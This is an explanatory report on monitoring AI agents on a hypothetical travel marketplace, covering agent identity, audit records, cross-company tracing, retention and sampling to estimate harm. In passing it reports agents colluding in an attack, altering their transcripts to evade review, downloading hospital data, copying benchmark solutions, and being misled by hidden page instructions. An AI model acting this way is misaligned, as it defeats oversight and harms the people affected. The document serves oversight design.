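A platform can easily count its accounts, but several agents may share one account, as when the trip agent starts five sub-agents under its own login. One operator can also spread its agents over hundreds of accounts. Chan and colleagues warn of Sybil attacks, in which someone creates many false identities to undermine a system such as an online vote.

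Reviews on the example marketplace show how well this can work. A hotel has 100 genuine reviews averaging 3 stars. Its owner opens 500 accounts, and an agent on each leaves one 5-star review. The average becomes

(100 × 3 + 500 × 5) ÷ 600 = 4.67 stars.

No single account has done anything unusual. The marketplace sees 500 satisfied customers, and a monitor that examines each account separately would agree.

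Signed requests would help if all 500 agents came through one deployer and the deployer disclosed that they served one customer, but not if the owner set up the agents independently and left their requests unsigned. Checking identity when accounts open would make the attack harder, because the owner would need 500 people willing to lend their names. It would also require every honest customer to prove who they are.

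Platforms should therefore publish separate counts of accounts, of signing deployers and of the instances those deployers report.

### Names or limits

Chan and colleagues argue that society needs to be able to attribute agents' acts to people or companies. Attribution discourages misuse, lets injured parties seek compensation, and helps courts apply existing law, for instance by providing evidence that an agent made a contract for a particular principal. Chan and colleagues accept that agent identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them. Tools for intervening in an agent's actions or undoing them help immediately, even if few organisations adopt them.

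Loosemore puts more weight on such tools. In the Know Your Agent approach, a service checks and records whatever evidence an agent presents. Before any consequential action, the service also applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh request for the person's approval, and it provides a receipt and a way to undo the result. These measures protect the service when an agent presents no evidence, and also when an attacker takes over a properly identified agent, since that agent's signature would still pass every check.

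*Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes the related point that, with an identity layer, a site can learn who is visiting but not whether to let them in. Cloudflare, despite its work on signatures, has also argued that sites need to know about intent and behaviour, since some bots are welcome and some humans aren't.

This objection is right about single transactions. A £600 cap on payments in the marketplace would work whether a person, a signed agent or an undeclared agent made the payment. Approval requests are weaker. An agent that controls the woman's browser may be able to click "yes" itself, so the request has to reach her in a way that the agent cannot answer. If 1% of the marketplace's 200 million daily events required approval, its users would face 2 million requests a day, an average of two for each agent, and many would soon approve them without reading.

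Limits are much less effective against harm spread over many permitted acts. Each of the 500 false reviews would be allowed under any reasonable cap, and the marketplace could discover the fraud only by connecting the accounts to one operator. Limits can also fail, as OpenAI's isolation did before the attack on Hugging Face. Responders then need to find out quickly whose agents to stop, which can take a long time without a shared identifier, as it did in that attack.

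Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what the identification is for. Settling who pays when an agent exceeds its budget requires knowing which parties were involved, what each had authority to do and what they did. A site that only offers agents a more convenient format needs much less information, and may not need to identify the agent at all. Even checking an agent's authority doesn't necessarily require a name. For example, a marketplace can enforce a £250 limit on the price of a room without identifying who set it.

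Flanagan is mainly concerned that sites could link one person's activities. She gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Chan and colleagues would answer that identities can stay hidden from all but authorised parties. Even with names hidden, a stable label could still let sites combine the trip, the condition and the interview into one profile, and someone might later attach a name to it.

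A reasonable scheme for the example marketplace would ask deployers to sign every request and to add an instance code, different for each platform, to payments, messages and posts. The deployer would keep the principal's name and disclose it only through an agreed legal process. Spending caps would have to apply to every account, including those of human customers, because the marketplace cannot tell which customers have let an agent use their browser.

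## Recording events and linking them across organisations

An identifier shows which agent made a request. To reconstruct a purchase, an investigator also needs a record of each step and a way to connect the steps, including those on another company's computers. The dispute over the Lisbon hotel room is a good test because the two agents belong to different deployers and interpreted "free cancellation until Friday" differently.

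### What one record contains

An event record is a short entry about one act. The table shows eleven fields filled in for the moment when the traveller's sub-agent accepts the hotel's offer of £230. Each deployer writes its own record.

| Field | Traveller's deployer | Hotel's deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 December, 14:02:11 | 3 December, 14:02:12 |
| Agent | Sub-agent 5c1 | Sales agent h20 |
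| Principal | Customer 7714, a code for the woman in Leeds | The hotel |
| Task | Book a room in Lisbon | Sell empty rooms |
| Parent event | Offer received from h20 | Acceptance received from 5c1 |
| Action | Accept the offer | Confirm the sale |
| Target | The hotel's listing | The room's calendar |
| Permission used | Spend up to £250 | Sell at £210 or more |
| Human approval | Not required | Not required |
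| Outcome | Booked at £230, confirmation 88213 | Sold at £230, confirmation 88213 |
| Pointer to content | Location and hash of the messages and reasoning | Location and hash of the messages and reasoning |

Each entry also needs a number of its own, so that later events can name it as their parent.

The approval field should never be blank. If the rules allowed the agent to act alone, the field should read "Not required", because a blank could also mean that nobody asked for an approval that was needed. *Auditable Agents* (2026) warns that a dashboard can record prompts and tool names and still fail an audit because it omits approvals or the caller's identity.

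The outcome field should describe what changed. Web servers answer a successful request with the code 200, which ordinary monitoring software treats as a sign that the system is healthy. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that when the caller is an agent, the code is not evidence that the result is correct. The marketplace would also return 200 if the agent booked a room in the wrong city.

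Some facts apply to a whole run, so the deployer can record them once. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) lists the versions of the model, the tool descriptions and the controls in force, such as the rule on when the agent must ask for approval. Without this record, someone reviewing the run months later cannot tell which rules applied at the time.

Both entries in the table are complete and accurate, yet neither shows the misunderstanding about Friday. An investigator would find it only by following the pointers to the messages and the reasoning. The entries also contain facts that each side needs to hide from the other. If the hotel's agent had known about the £250 limit, it would have had little reason to offer £230. Deployers therefore can't fix partial records by sending each other everything.

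### How a trace connects the records

Engineers developed distributed tracing to follow one request through the many services behind a large website. It records each piece of work as a span, with a start time, an end time, a parent and labelled details. The sub-agent's search for a room could be one span, with a shorter span inside it for each message. AAIF, a foundation for open agent software, recommends recording every model call and tool call as nested spans, with the agent's full run at the top.

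The identifiers travel with the work as follows.

1. When the woman makes her request, her agent's software generates a random trace identifier and opens the first span.
2. The agent starts the sub-agent and passes on the trace identifier and the number of its own span. The sub-agent opens a new span under the same trace identifier and records the agent's span as the parent.
3. The sub-agent sends a message through the marketplace. Its software adds a line to the request, called a header, with the trace identifier and the number of the current span. W3C Trace Context, the web standard for this header, gives the trace identifier 32 characters and the span number 16.
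4. The marketplace opens its own span, records the sub-agent's span as the parent, and forwards the message to the hotel's agent with an updated header.
5. Each party sends its finished spans to a store. Software groups the spans that share a trace identifier and uses the parent links to arrange them as a tree.

No single computer has to handle the whole task, but if one program drops the header, everything after it appears as a separate trace with no visible cause.

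OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides common formats and software for producing traces. Its conventions for generative AI standardise field names so that one company's software can read another's traces. By late 2025 the conventions covered model calls, agent runs and tool calls, with details such as the model's name and the number of tokens used. Recording the text of prompts and replies was optional.

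Work to extend the conventions to agents was still under way in July 2026, according to *Towards an Agent Operating System*. The paper found that OpenTelemetry spans did not capture where an agent's reasoning came from or how fresh its stored memories were. An outdated memory may cause a failure much later. In the paper's example, an agent reads an outdated memory at step 3 and fails at step 18. A trace that shows only the calls around step 18 would point to the wrong cause.

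AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents, focuses on multi-agent systems. Its *Observability and Evaluation* describes a common data schema and a software development kit that records activity in agents and in two messaging protocols, SLIM and A2A. Developers can then see which agents exchanged messages and what each one did. Another component calculates metrics from the traces, such as whether the agents looped unnecessarily.

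Recording at the protocol level could reach many agents at once. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that over 150 organisations support A2A. But supporting a protocol doesn't oblige a company to record its traffic or share the records. AGNTCY's complete view of a run is realistic for the traveller's agent and its sub-agents, which share a deployer. Extending that view to the hotel's agent depends on another company cooperating, and that company has its own interests in a dispute.

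### Where the trace breaks

The hotel's deployer may discard the incoming trace identifier and start a new trace. W3C Trace Context allows this, and it's a sensible precaution because a stranger could send misleading identifiers. The traveller's trace then stops at the sent message, and the hotel records its receipt and what follows in a separate trace.

An investigator could try to match the two records by time. The example marketplace handles about 2,300 events a second, so if the clocks may differ by up to a second in either direction, about 4,600 events are candidates. The hotel's name and the price would narrow these down, but only for someone with access to both sets of records.

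Even when organisations keep the trace identifier, it shows only that two events belong to the same task, not who acted, for whom or with what authority. An agent that works through its user's browser may send no trace header, because it loads pages like any other visitor.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work to agents, responsible for keeping records coherent across organisations. That works for the traveller's agent and its sub-agent, but when two companies' agents negotiate, nobody operates a layer above both. The marketplace comes closest, because it carries the messages and can set rules for its users.

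### The IETF proposal

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF and last updated on 7 September, contains the most detailed plan for carrying a trace across this boundary. Each participant records its own behaviour, and a shared "audit context" links the records. The draft proposes four types of record.

| Record | What it captures | In the hotel booking |
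|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals, refusals and conversation between agents | The woman's request; the messages about cancellation |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and its limits | The agent lets the sub-agent spend up to £250 |
| Authorisation transition | Each change in permission and what triggered it | The woman raises the limit, or it expires |
| Action | What happened, at the point where it took effect | The marketplace registers a booking at £230 |

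An auditor who replays the permission changes in order can work out what the sub-agent was allowed to do at any moment. The reviewers of OpenAI's incidents also needed this information.

The audit context extends the ordinary trace header. Besides the trace identifier and the preceding event, it records the acting agent, the party the agent acts for, the earlier steps of delegation, and a reference to the permission now in force. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest putting this context in request headers or inside the agent's access token. The receiving service would then log the request as it arrived, independently of the agent's own report.

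They also want the store of records to be separate from the agent. One alternative is for each company to run its own store and send the other copies of its records over the connection their agents already use. This needs no outside service but requires more trust in the two companies.

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a dispute much like the one in Lisbon. A user asks for a cheap flight, the request passes through agents run by a booking agency and an airline, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. With linked records, the user could find out which agent was at fault and ask the right company for a refund.

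The design doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude. A company that receives the audit context may also learn more than it should, including how large the task is and which agents worked on it earlier. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that when a request leaves an organisation, the list of delegations be replaced with a code that only that organisation could decode. The traveller's deployer could hide the £250 limit from the hotel in the same way, but an investigator would again depend on that deployer to explain the code.

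This work is at an early stage. The draft calls its field names placeholders, and no IETF working group has adopted it. At the San Francisco meeting of 14–20 November, the IETF session on delegation and traceability was a preliminary discussion of whether and how to organise the work. Its 90-minute agenda included half an hour to debate the scope and charter of a possible group and excluded presentations of proposed solutions.

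Even the meaning of the "agent" field is unsettled. Flanagan reports that another session at the meeting discussed how existing standards blur the distinction between the identity of a piece of software and that of one running copy. If one company's records name the software and another's name the running copy, an investigator cannot match them.

The example marketplace can, without waiting for a standard, give every negotiation a number, attach it to each message, and require both deployers to store it with their records. The confirmation number 88213 already does this for the completed sale, but a number issued at the start would also cover offers that fell through. A customer could also quote it in a complaint. The number would work only inside the marketplace, so the woman's earlier flight search would remain in a separate trace unless her deployer connected the two.

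### How much to keep

If the fields of each of the marketplace's 200 million daily events take up 1 kilobyte (KB), the daily total is

200 million × 1 KB = 200 gigabytes (GB).

If the content of each event, such as messages and page text, averages 20 KB, it adds

200 million × 20 KB = 4 terabytes (TB) a day.

A full year of both would be about 1,530 TB. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing it would cost about $31,000 a month. Backup copies and the indexes that make records searchable could multiply that several times, but a marketplace with a million active agents could probably still afford it. The stronger reason to delete content is that it includes people's travel plans, addresses and medical needs, which could leak.

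Some content is more useful later than other content. Suppose that 2% of events are payments, public posts, permission changes, new sub-agents or final terms of a deal. The marketplace could keep the content of those 4 million daily events for a year and delete the content of other events after a month, unless the law requires otherwise.

| What the marketplace keeps | Added each day | Kept for | Total stored |
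|---|---|---|---|
| Fields of every event, with a hash of its content | 200 GB | 1 year | 73 TB |
| Content of the most consequential 2% | 80 GB | 1 year | 29 TB |
| Content of the other 98% | 3.92 TB | 30 days | 118 TB |

The total is 220 TB, about a seventh of what it would take to keep everything for a year.

The 30-day limit is the weakest part of this plan. The public learned about the agents on DseWiki 103 days after their first post, and OpenAI discovered many of its other incidents months late. The plan would have preserved the DseWiki posts, because posts are among the 2%. It would also have kept the record of another OpenAI agent downloading hospital data, but not the content of that data. Keeping ordinary content for 120 days would raise the total to about 573 TB. Suspending deletion for a whole trace as soon as someone raises an alert or complains would need less storage, but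 it helps only if someone does so within the month.

A hash, typically 32 bytes long, lets an examiner check that a copy of a message produced later matches the original, but nobody can rebuild the message from it. If both deployers have deleted their copies, the hash proves only that some message once existed. Hashing is therefore most useful when another party holds the content. For example, the traveller's deployer could keep the agent's reasoning on its own computers and give the marketplace only the hash.

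Summaries preserve some meaning in much less space, but they lose exact wording. A summary of the hotel negotiation might well read "£230 with free cancellation" and leave out "until Friday", which caused the dispute. The marketplace should therefore include the terms of a deal in the content it keeps word for word.

### What current systems record

Many agents run on software that doesn't produce such records. Le Fil IA's *Il faut d'urgence surveiller en temps réel les actions des agents d'IA* (2026) summarises an October opinion article from MIT Technology Review about a study of the four most widely used frameworks for building agents. The researchers found no persistent agent identifiers and no record of which humans had approved which tasks. They compare this to a bank that gives its thousand employees new badges every day and keeps no record of managers' approvals.

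AI wrote the French summary and no human checked it before publication, so its details may be unreliable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes related gaps in three frameworks. OpenAI's Agents SDK has built-in tracing, but the deployer must add a lineage record, which shows where information came from. CrewAI leaves identity to the deployer. AutoGen's agents can talk in group chats, and the deployer has to connect the traces of free-form conversations. A competent deployer can fill these gaps, but each deployer may do so differently or not at all, which makes an investigator's work harder.

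Shared platforms for agents also have gaps in their logging. Dey and Viradecha tested Agentverse, which hosts agents and provides a public directory with over 36,000 entries. In early 2026, its logs could be read only by a program that repeatedly requested the latest entries. Agentverse kept only a moving window of recent entries and offered no search. If a customer complained after the window had passed, the investigator would need a copy that the agent's developer had happened to save. Dey and Viradecha expected the service to change quickly, so some of these gaps may have closed.

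Survey responses suggest that many companies cannot reliably trace agents even internally. In Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a survey paid for by the identity-software company Strata, 28% of respondents could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system in all their environments, and another 46% could do so in some. Yet 45% reported having end-to-end session tracing, so at least 17% had such tracing but could not reliably identify who was behind every action. One likely explanation is that their traces connected the steps without recording the principal.

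Strata benefits from alarming figures, and respondents may define "reliably" differently. But if 28% is roughly right, and two organisations like those surveyed are paired at random, both can trace their side of a deal in only about 8% of cases (0.28 × 0.28).

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources about agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37, the placement of checkpoints in six, and a way for affected people to challenge an action in only one. The researchers chose sources with plenty of technical detail and could not see undisclosed controls, so these counts don't show how common the safeguards are in practice. The counts do suggest that developers write much more about recording actions than about the safeguards that rely on those records when an action was wrong.

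### Logging reasoning or only actions

The marketplace can log most actions without the agent's help. A booking, for example, leaves a record on the marketplace's own computers, whatever the agent writes about it. The agent's reasoning exists only on the agent's side, takes up far more space than a record of its actions, and is likely to include private details about the user's circumstances.

Yet a record of actions alone often cannot explain what went wrong. The agents' reasoning revealed the motive for the Hugging Face attack, and in the hotel dispute it would show how each agent interpreted the cancellation terms. The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers log how an agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. If an agent had read a web page containing hidden instructions, investigators could use the record of that influence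 to tell whether an attacker had misled the agent or it had made an ordinary mistake.

However, a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks, because it can omit what influenced the model's choice. Some model providers don't show it to deployers at all. Agents may also alter their transcripts, as some did in the Hugging Face case. The AI Security Institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, so a system that depends on readable reasoning may become less informative over time.

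*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes testing whether a log is complete by comparing it with a record the agent does not write. For the hotel booking, that record could be the marketplace's log or the payment company's. If only one payment appears in the agent's reasoning but the payment company recorded two, the investigator should believe the payment company.

The marketplace should therefore require every deployer to record its agents' actions, and check those records against its own log. It should require records of reasoning only for consequential events, and the deployer should keep them under the same one-year limit as the other content of those events. The deployer would send the marketplace a hash of the reasoning when the agent makes the booking, before either side knows there will be a dispute.

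## Sampling: how much activity to examine, and which

The example marketplace can afford to record all 200 million of its daily events, but not to have people read them all. Even with AI models to help, reviewers will examine only a small fraction. How the marketplace should choose that fraction depends on whether it wants to estimate how common a harm is or to catch rare, serious cases.

A sample that works well for measuring how common a harm is can be nearly useless for finding individual cases, and vice versa. Suppose one event in a million is a payment by a hijacked agent, and there are 200 such payments a day. A random sample of 384,000 events, enough to measure a more common harm precisely, has about one chance in three of including at least one of them. A search for payments to newly opened accounts might find 150 of the 200. But the search would not show how common hijacking is,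 because nobody would know how many cases it had missed.

### Estimating how common a harm is

Prevalence is the share of all activity that is of a given harmful kind. To estimate it, the marketplace can pick events at random, have people judge each one, and calculate the harmful share. The number of events it needs depends on the prevalence, *p*, and on the acceptable error, *r*, as a fraction of *p*. For 95% confidence,

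n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (p × r²).

At a prevalence of 0.1%, an estimate within 10% of the true value requires about 384,000 events, and an estimate within 50% requires about 15,400. At ten seconds an event, one person would need 133 working days to review the larger sample and just over five to review the smaller one. These sample sizes would hardly change for a marketplace ten times as large. The smaller sample is often good enough. For example, it will show the increase if a harm triples after a new agent launches.

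Finding no cases in a sample is weaker evidence than it seems. If reviewers find none in *n* random events, they can be 95% confident that the prevalence is below about 3 ÷ *n* (the rule of three). One person can read roughly 3,000 events in a day, and finding no cases among them would put the limit at about 0.1%. On the marketplace, there could still be up to about 200,000 harmful events a day.

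Small samples give imprecise estimates even of common behaviour. In METR's random sample from the Hugging Face case, nine of 30 agents (30%) had received work from one coordinator. The 95% interval is roughly 17% to 48%, or between 200 and 575 agents in a group of 1,200. Narrowing it to five percentage points either way would have required about 255 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

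The marketplace also has to decide what to count. A fraudulent listing is one event, but 50,000 agents may read it. The image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a given rule, so a widely seen item counts for more (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). For payments, the share of money lost to fraud may be more useful than the share of payments that are fraudulent.

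### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

An AI detector can judge far more events than people can, but its mistakes distort the estimate. Suppose a detector checks every event on the marketplace and flags 0.3% of them. Earlier tests showed that it flags 80% of harmful events, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless ones, which is its false positive rate. The flags are a mixture of both:

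flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

Solving for the prevalence gives

(0.3% − 0.2%) ÷ (80% − 0.2%) ≈ 0.125%.

This correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges. For one day on the marketplace, the rounded figures are:

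| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 200,000 | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| Harmless events | 400,000 | 199.35 million | 199.75 million |
| All events | 600,000 | 199.4 million | 200 million |

When harmful events are rare, two-thirds of a detector's flags can be false even if it wrongly flags only one harmless event in 500. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, even a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. Pinterest therefore tunes its AI labeller mainly to avoid false positives.

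The corrected figure depends heavily on the error rates. If the detector's false positive rate were 0.25%, the prevalence would be 0.063%, half the original estimate. To measure the false positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check about 30,700 harmless events, twice the work of estimating the prevalence directly to within 50%. The detector saves labour only if the marketplace can reuse the result of this check on later days, which it can do while the detector and the activity stay much the same.

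The correction matters less for common problems. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security weaknesses in skills, which are add-on packages that extend an agent's abilities, and flagged 26.1% of those it examined. In a validation set, the classifier caught 82.5% of vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the others. Because these errors nearly cancelled out, the corrected figure was 26.5%.

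Correcting for a detector's errors doesn't work if the detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that monitored transaction agents in live use and recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one batch it raised no flags at all. Even when a weak detector raises some flags, the corrected estimate is unstable. With a sensitivity of 20%, the formula divides by 0.198 instead of 0.798, so any error in the flagged share becomes about five times as large in the estimate.

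*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also considers an estimator that relies more on human judgement. People label a small random sample, and the detector labels both that sample and a much larger one. The estimate is

human rate in the small sample + λ × (detector's rate in the large sample − its rate in the small one).

The multiplier λ depends on how well the detector's labels predict the human labels. If the two are unrelated, λ is close to zero and the estimate is based on the human labels alone.

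### Looking harder where harm is likely

With simple random sampling, reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless events. In stratified sampling, the marketplace divides events into groups and samples some groups more heavily. To correct for the uneven sampling, it weights each sampled event by one divided by its probability of selection (the Horvitz–Thompson estimator), so an event with a 1 in 200 chance of selection counts as 200 events.

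Suppose a risk score based on features such as account age puts 1% of events in a high-risk group, and reviewers examine 10,000 events from each group.

| Group | Events | Weight of each reviewed event | Harmful events found | Estimated harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 2 million | 200 | 900 | 180,000 |
| Low risk | 198 million | 19,800 | 1 | 19,800 |

The total is 199,800 harmful events, or a prevalence of 0.1%. Without the weights, the marketplace would have calculated 901 out of 20,000, or 4.5%, which is 45 times too high.

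Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the low-risk group, where finding one case in 10,000 reviews is compatible with as many as 110,000 harmful events. The marketplace would learn more by moving some reviews to that group, since the 900 cases found in the other group already give a fairly precise figure.

Pinterest uses a finer version of this method, in which each item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score. The score affects only selection, and a separate AI labeller decides whether the item breaks a rule. For the same number of labels, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

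Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate worse. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score narrowed the margin of error by 46%. When they raised the score to the fourth power, so that it dominated the selection, the margin became 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score. Harmful items with low scores then rarely entered the sample, but each one that did carried enough weight to change the whole estimate.

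Before releasing a model, developers can also estimate how often it will fail by making it fail more often in tests. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) does this by altering the model's internal weights, then uses sampling weights to calculate how often the original model would fail. Rates as low as one in a billion matter at scale, because an event that rare would happen on the marketplace about every five days. But a platform cannot make other companies' agents fail more often, so it can only choose among events that have already occurred.

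### Why part of the sample must stay random

Weights cannot represent events that had no chance of selection. If reviewers looked only at the high-risk group, they would put the prevalence at 0.09%, even if fraudsters learned to keep their scores low and the harm in the low-risk group grew tenfold. The marketplace also needs randomly selected events to measure its detector's sensitivity, because flagged events don't show what the detector missed.

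Drawing part of the sample at random from all events also limits how large the weights can get. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calls this defensive sampling. If a tenth of the sample is drawn this way, no event can have more than ten times the weight it would have in a fully random sample of the same size.

Random samples can also indicate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. The Good–Turing estimator, a formula from 1953, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the sample size. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 random agent sessions and find 60 kinds of failure, 12 of which appeared only once. The chance that the next session contains a new kind is about 12 ÷ 10,000, or 0.12%.

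The basic formula applies to a sample whose size the tester fixed in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that lets a tester check the result after every session and stop once the risk is low enough. On a dataset of about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, this version took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. When a cheaper AI labeller did some of the labelling, the method needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions.

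Those results depend on the tester knowing how the sampled tasks differ from the ones agents will later face. New deployers and models keep changing what happens on a marketplace, so a reassuring result from March would be weak evidence about activity in June. The marketplace would have to keep drawing new random samples.

### Choosing traces at the start or the end

The marketplace can choose its sample after the fact because it keeps its records for at least a month. Many companies instead save money by discarding most traces as they collect them. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes two points at which their software can select which traces to keep.

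In head sampling, the software decides whether to keep a trace when the trace begins, for example by keeping a random 5%. This uses few resources and produces a proper random sample. But because the software decides before anything has gone wrong, a company that keeps 5% of its traces will lose the traces of about 95% of its serious incidents.

In tail sampling, the software waits until each trace is complete, so it can keep every trace that contains an error. It has to store everything until then, which may take hundreds of computers on a large system. The marketplace's events and their content amount to about 4.2 TB a day, so waiting an hour would require storing about 175 GB, and waiting a week about 29 TB.

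With agents, it is also hard to tell when a trace is complete. The Lisbon booking appears to end when the hotel confirms the room, but the failure shows up when the traveller cancels on Friday. An hour after the confirmation, the trace would still show a successful booking, and a sampler might well discard it.

*Gleaner* (2026) reports that engineers widely consider random head sampling inadequate. That criticism is fair when the aim is to diagnose faults, but the marketplace needs a random sample to estimate prevalence, because a collection of errors would be misleading. *Gleaner* also finds that existing tail samplers choose what to keep based almost entirely on which services called each other and whether each step succeeded, so they would miss a booking in the wrong city.

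Both methods normally keep or discard a trace as a whole. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) proposes choosing individual spans instead. The marketplace could then keep the agreed terms of a booking and discard forty similar searches before it. But if one of those searches led the agent to a page with hidden instructions, the record of that search would be lost.

### Keeping both sides of an exchange

A good random sample of agents can still be a poor sample of their interactions. An investigator of the cancellation dispute would need traces from both the traveller's agent and the hotel's agent. If the two deployers each independently keep a random 1% of their agents' traces, together they keep both sides of about one negotiation in 10,000.

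The same problem affects groups. Suppose five agents collude and the marketplace samples 1% of agents independently. At least two of the five appear in the sample about 0.1% of the time:

1 − 0.99⁵ − (5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴) ≈ 0.001.

A random sample of 1% of agents would include about 12 from a group of 1,200, like the one on the message board in the Hugging Face case. A reviewer might notice that the 12 behaved alike but would see very little of how the group worked together. If each of the board's 70,000 messages had passed between just two agents, the sample would include both the sender and the recipient of about seven messages.

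The remedy is to sample whole conversations, which the parties can do without consulting each other each time.

1. Every party records the same identifier for the conversation.
2. Each party applies the same hash function to the identifier. The result works like a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Each party keeps its records if the number is at least 0.99.

If all parties use a shared number to decide which conversations to keep, they can keep the same 1%. Both sides of a negotiation are then kept 1 time in 100, instead of 1 in 10,000 if each party samples independently. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* specifies a similar method, which can use part of the trace identifier as the random number. The parties can also choose different rates. In OpenTelemetry's example, three services keep all traces, 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. With a shared random number, 1 trace in 1,000 is complete, compared with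 1 in 10,000 if the services choose independently.

OpenTelemetry designed this for services that cooperate. On an open platform, the identifier may change from one deployer to the next, and a dishonest deployer could pick identifiers that always fall outside the sample. The marketplace can avoid both problems by hashing its own negotiation number together with a secret key. It should announce the selected conversations only after they end, so that agents cannot behave better in just those conversations. Deployers would have to keep all their records until the announcement.

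When members of a group never share a conversation, the marketplace can instead sample neighbourhoods, for example by choosing 1% of payment accounts at random and keeping the traces of every agent that used them. If the five colluding agents all send money to one account, this has a 1% chance of capturing all five. An agent's weight then depends on how many accounts it uses. An agent that uses one account has a 1% chance of selection and should count for 100 agents, while one that uses ten has about a 10% chance and should count for about 10.

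Sampling in clusters also makes prevalence estimates less precise, because events in one conversation tend to resemble each other. If conversations average 20 events with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9.

The estimate that needed 15,400 separate events would then need about 44,700.

### Following links from a flagged case

A 1% sample of neighbourhoods still misses any particular group 99% of the time. When reviewers find a suspicious agent, they should look beyond the sample, first at the agents it dealt with and then at those agents' contacts. They could then reconstruct most of a 1,200-member group from any one of its 12 members in the sample.

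The agents they reach this way are not a random selection, because agents with many contacts are easier to reach and the search starts where harm has already occurred. Suppose a random sample of 10,000 conversations contains 10 frauds, a rate of 0.1%. Reviewers follow the links and find 200 more. Adding these to the sample would raise the estimated rate to 2.1% (210 frauds in 10,200 conversations).

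Weights cannot fix this, because nobody knows the probability of reaching each case. For this reason, OpenTelemetry's specification leaves the weight undefined for any span selected by a non-random rule. So the marketplace should label every examined trace with how it was chosen, and leave the followed cases out of its prevalence estimates.

The way transcripts are selected limits what can be concluded from them, as METR's investigation shows. Its first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, and a later set of 1,196 came from a search for agents that had used the message board. The finding that over 90% of active agents joined the attack therefore applies to agents on the board, not to the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

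METR used random sampling to check how complete its collection was. It drew 100 messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this it concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. If it had found transcripts for all 100 messages, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 3% on the missing share.

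### Picking traces for people to read

Reviewers who want to find problems can use simple clues to decide what to read. In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) tested clues that software can detect without running an AI model, such as a user rephrasing a request or an agent repeating a failed action. They compared 100 traces chosen using these clues with 100 long conversations and 100 random traces, all from a test in which agents served simulated airline and retail customers. Three experts judged whether each trace gave a developer an idea for improving the agent, without knowing how the trace had been chosen.

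The experts found 82% of the traces selected using signals informative, compared with 74% of the long conversations and 54% of the random ones. The advantage over random selection is clear, but the eight-point lead over picking long conversations could be due to chance. The experts also counted good examples of success as informative, so the figures don't measure how well the signals would work for finding harm.

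Reviewers who look only for known signs of misbehaviour may miss new kinds. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) instead compares groups of agents and shows reviewers the actions that are unusually common in one group. On a coding test called Commit0, one model stood out for reading the project's history, from which it had been copying the original solution. After the test's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%.

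Zhong and colleagues estimate that, across three tests, their tool reduced the number of actions a reviewer had to read before finding a problem by a factor of 6 to 23. In the test with the largest gain, reviewers would find a confirmed case after reading about four actions, compared with 91 under random selection. The marketplace could use the same method to compare deployers, or to compare this week's activity with last week's. The method would miss misbehavior that was equally common in every group.

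Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Q: How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, recommend combining a random baseline with targeted signals. They note that a small random batch can miss rare cases, and that an extreme value, such as an unusually large number of tool calls, may be unrelated to quality.

### Events that nobody logged

Even a perfect random sample represents only the events in the log. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tries to estimate how many events are missing with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose a deployer's log contains 900 payments, the marketplace's log contains 800, and 720 appear in both. The deployer's log then contains 90% of the payments in the marketplace's log. If it also contains 90% of all payments, the total is 1,000. The two logs together contain 980, so about 20 payments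 are in neither.

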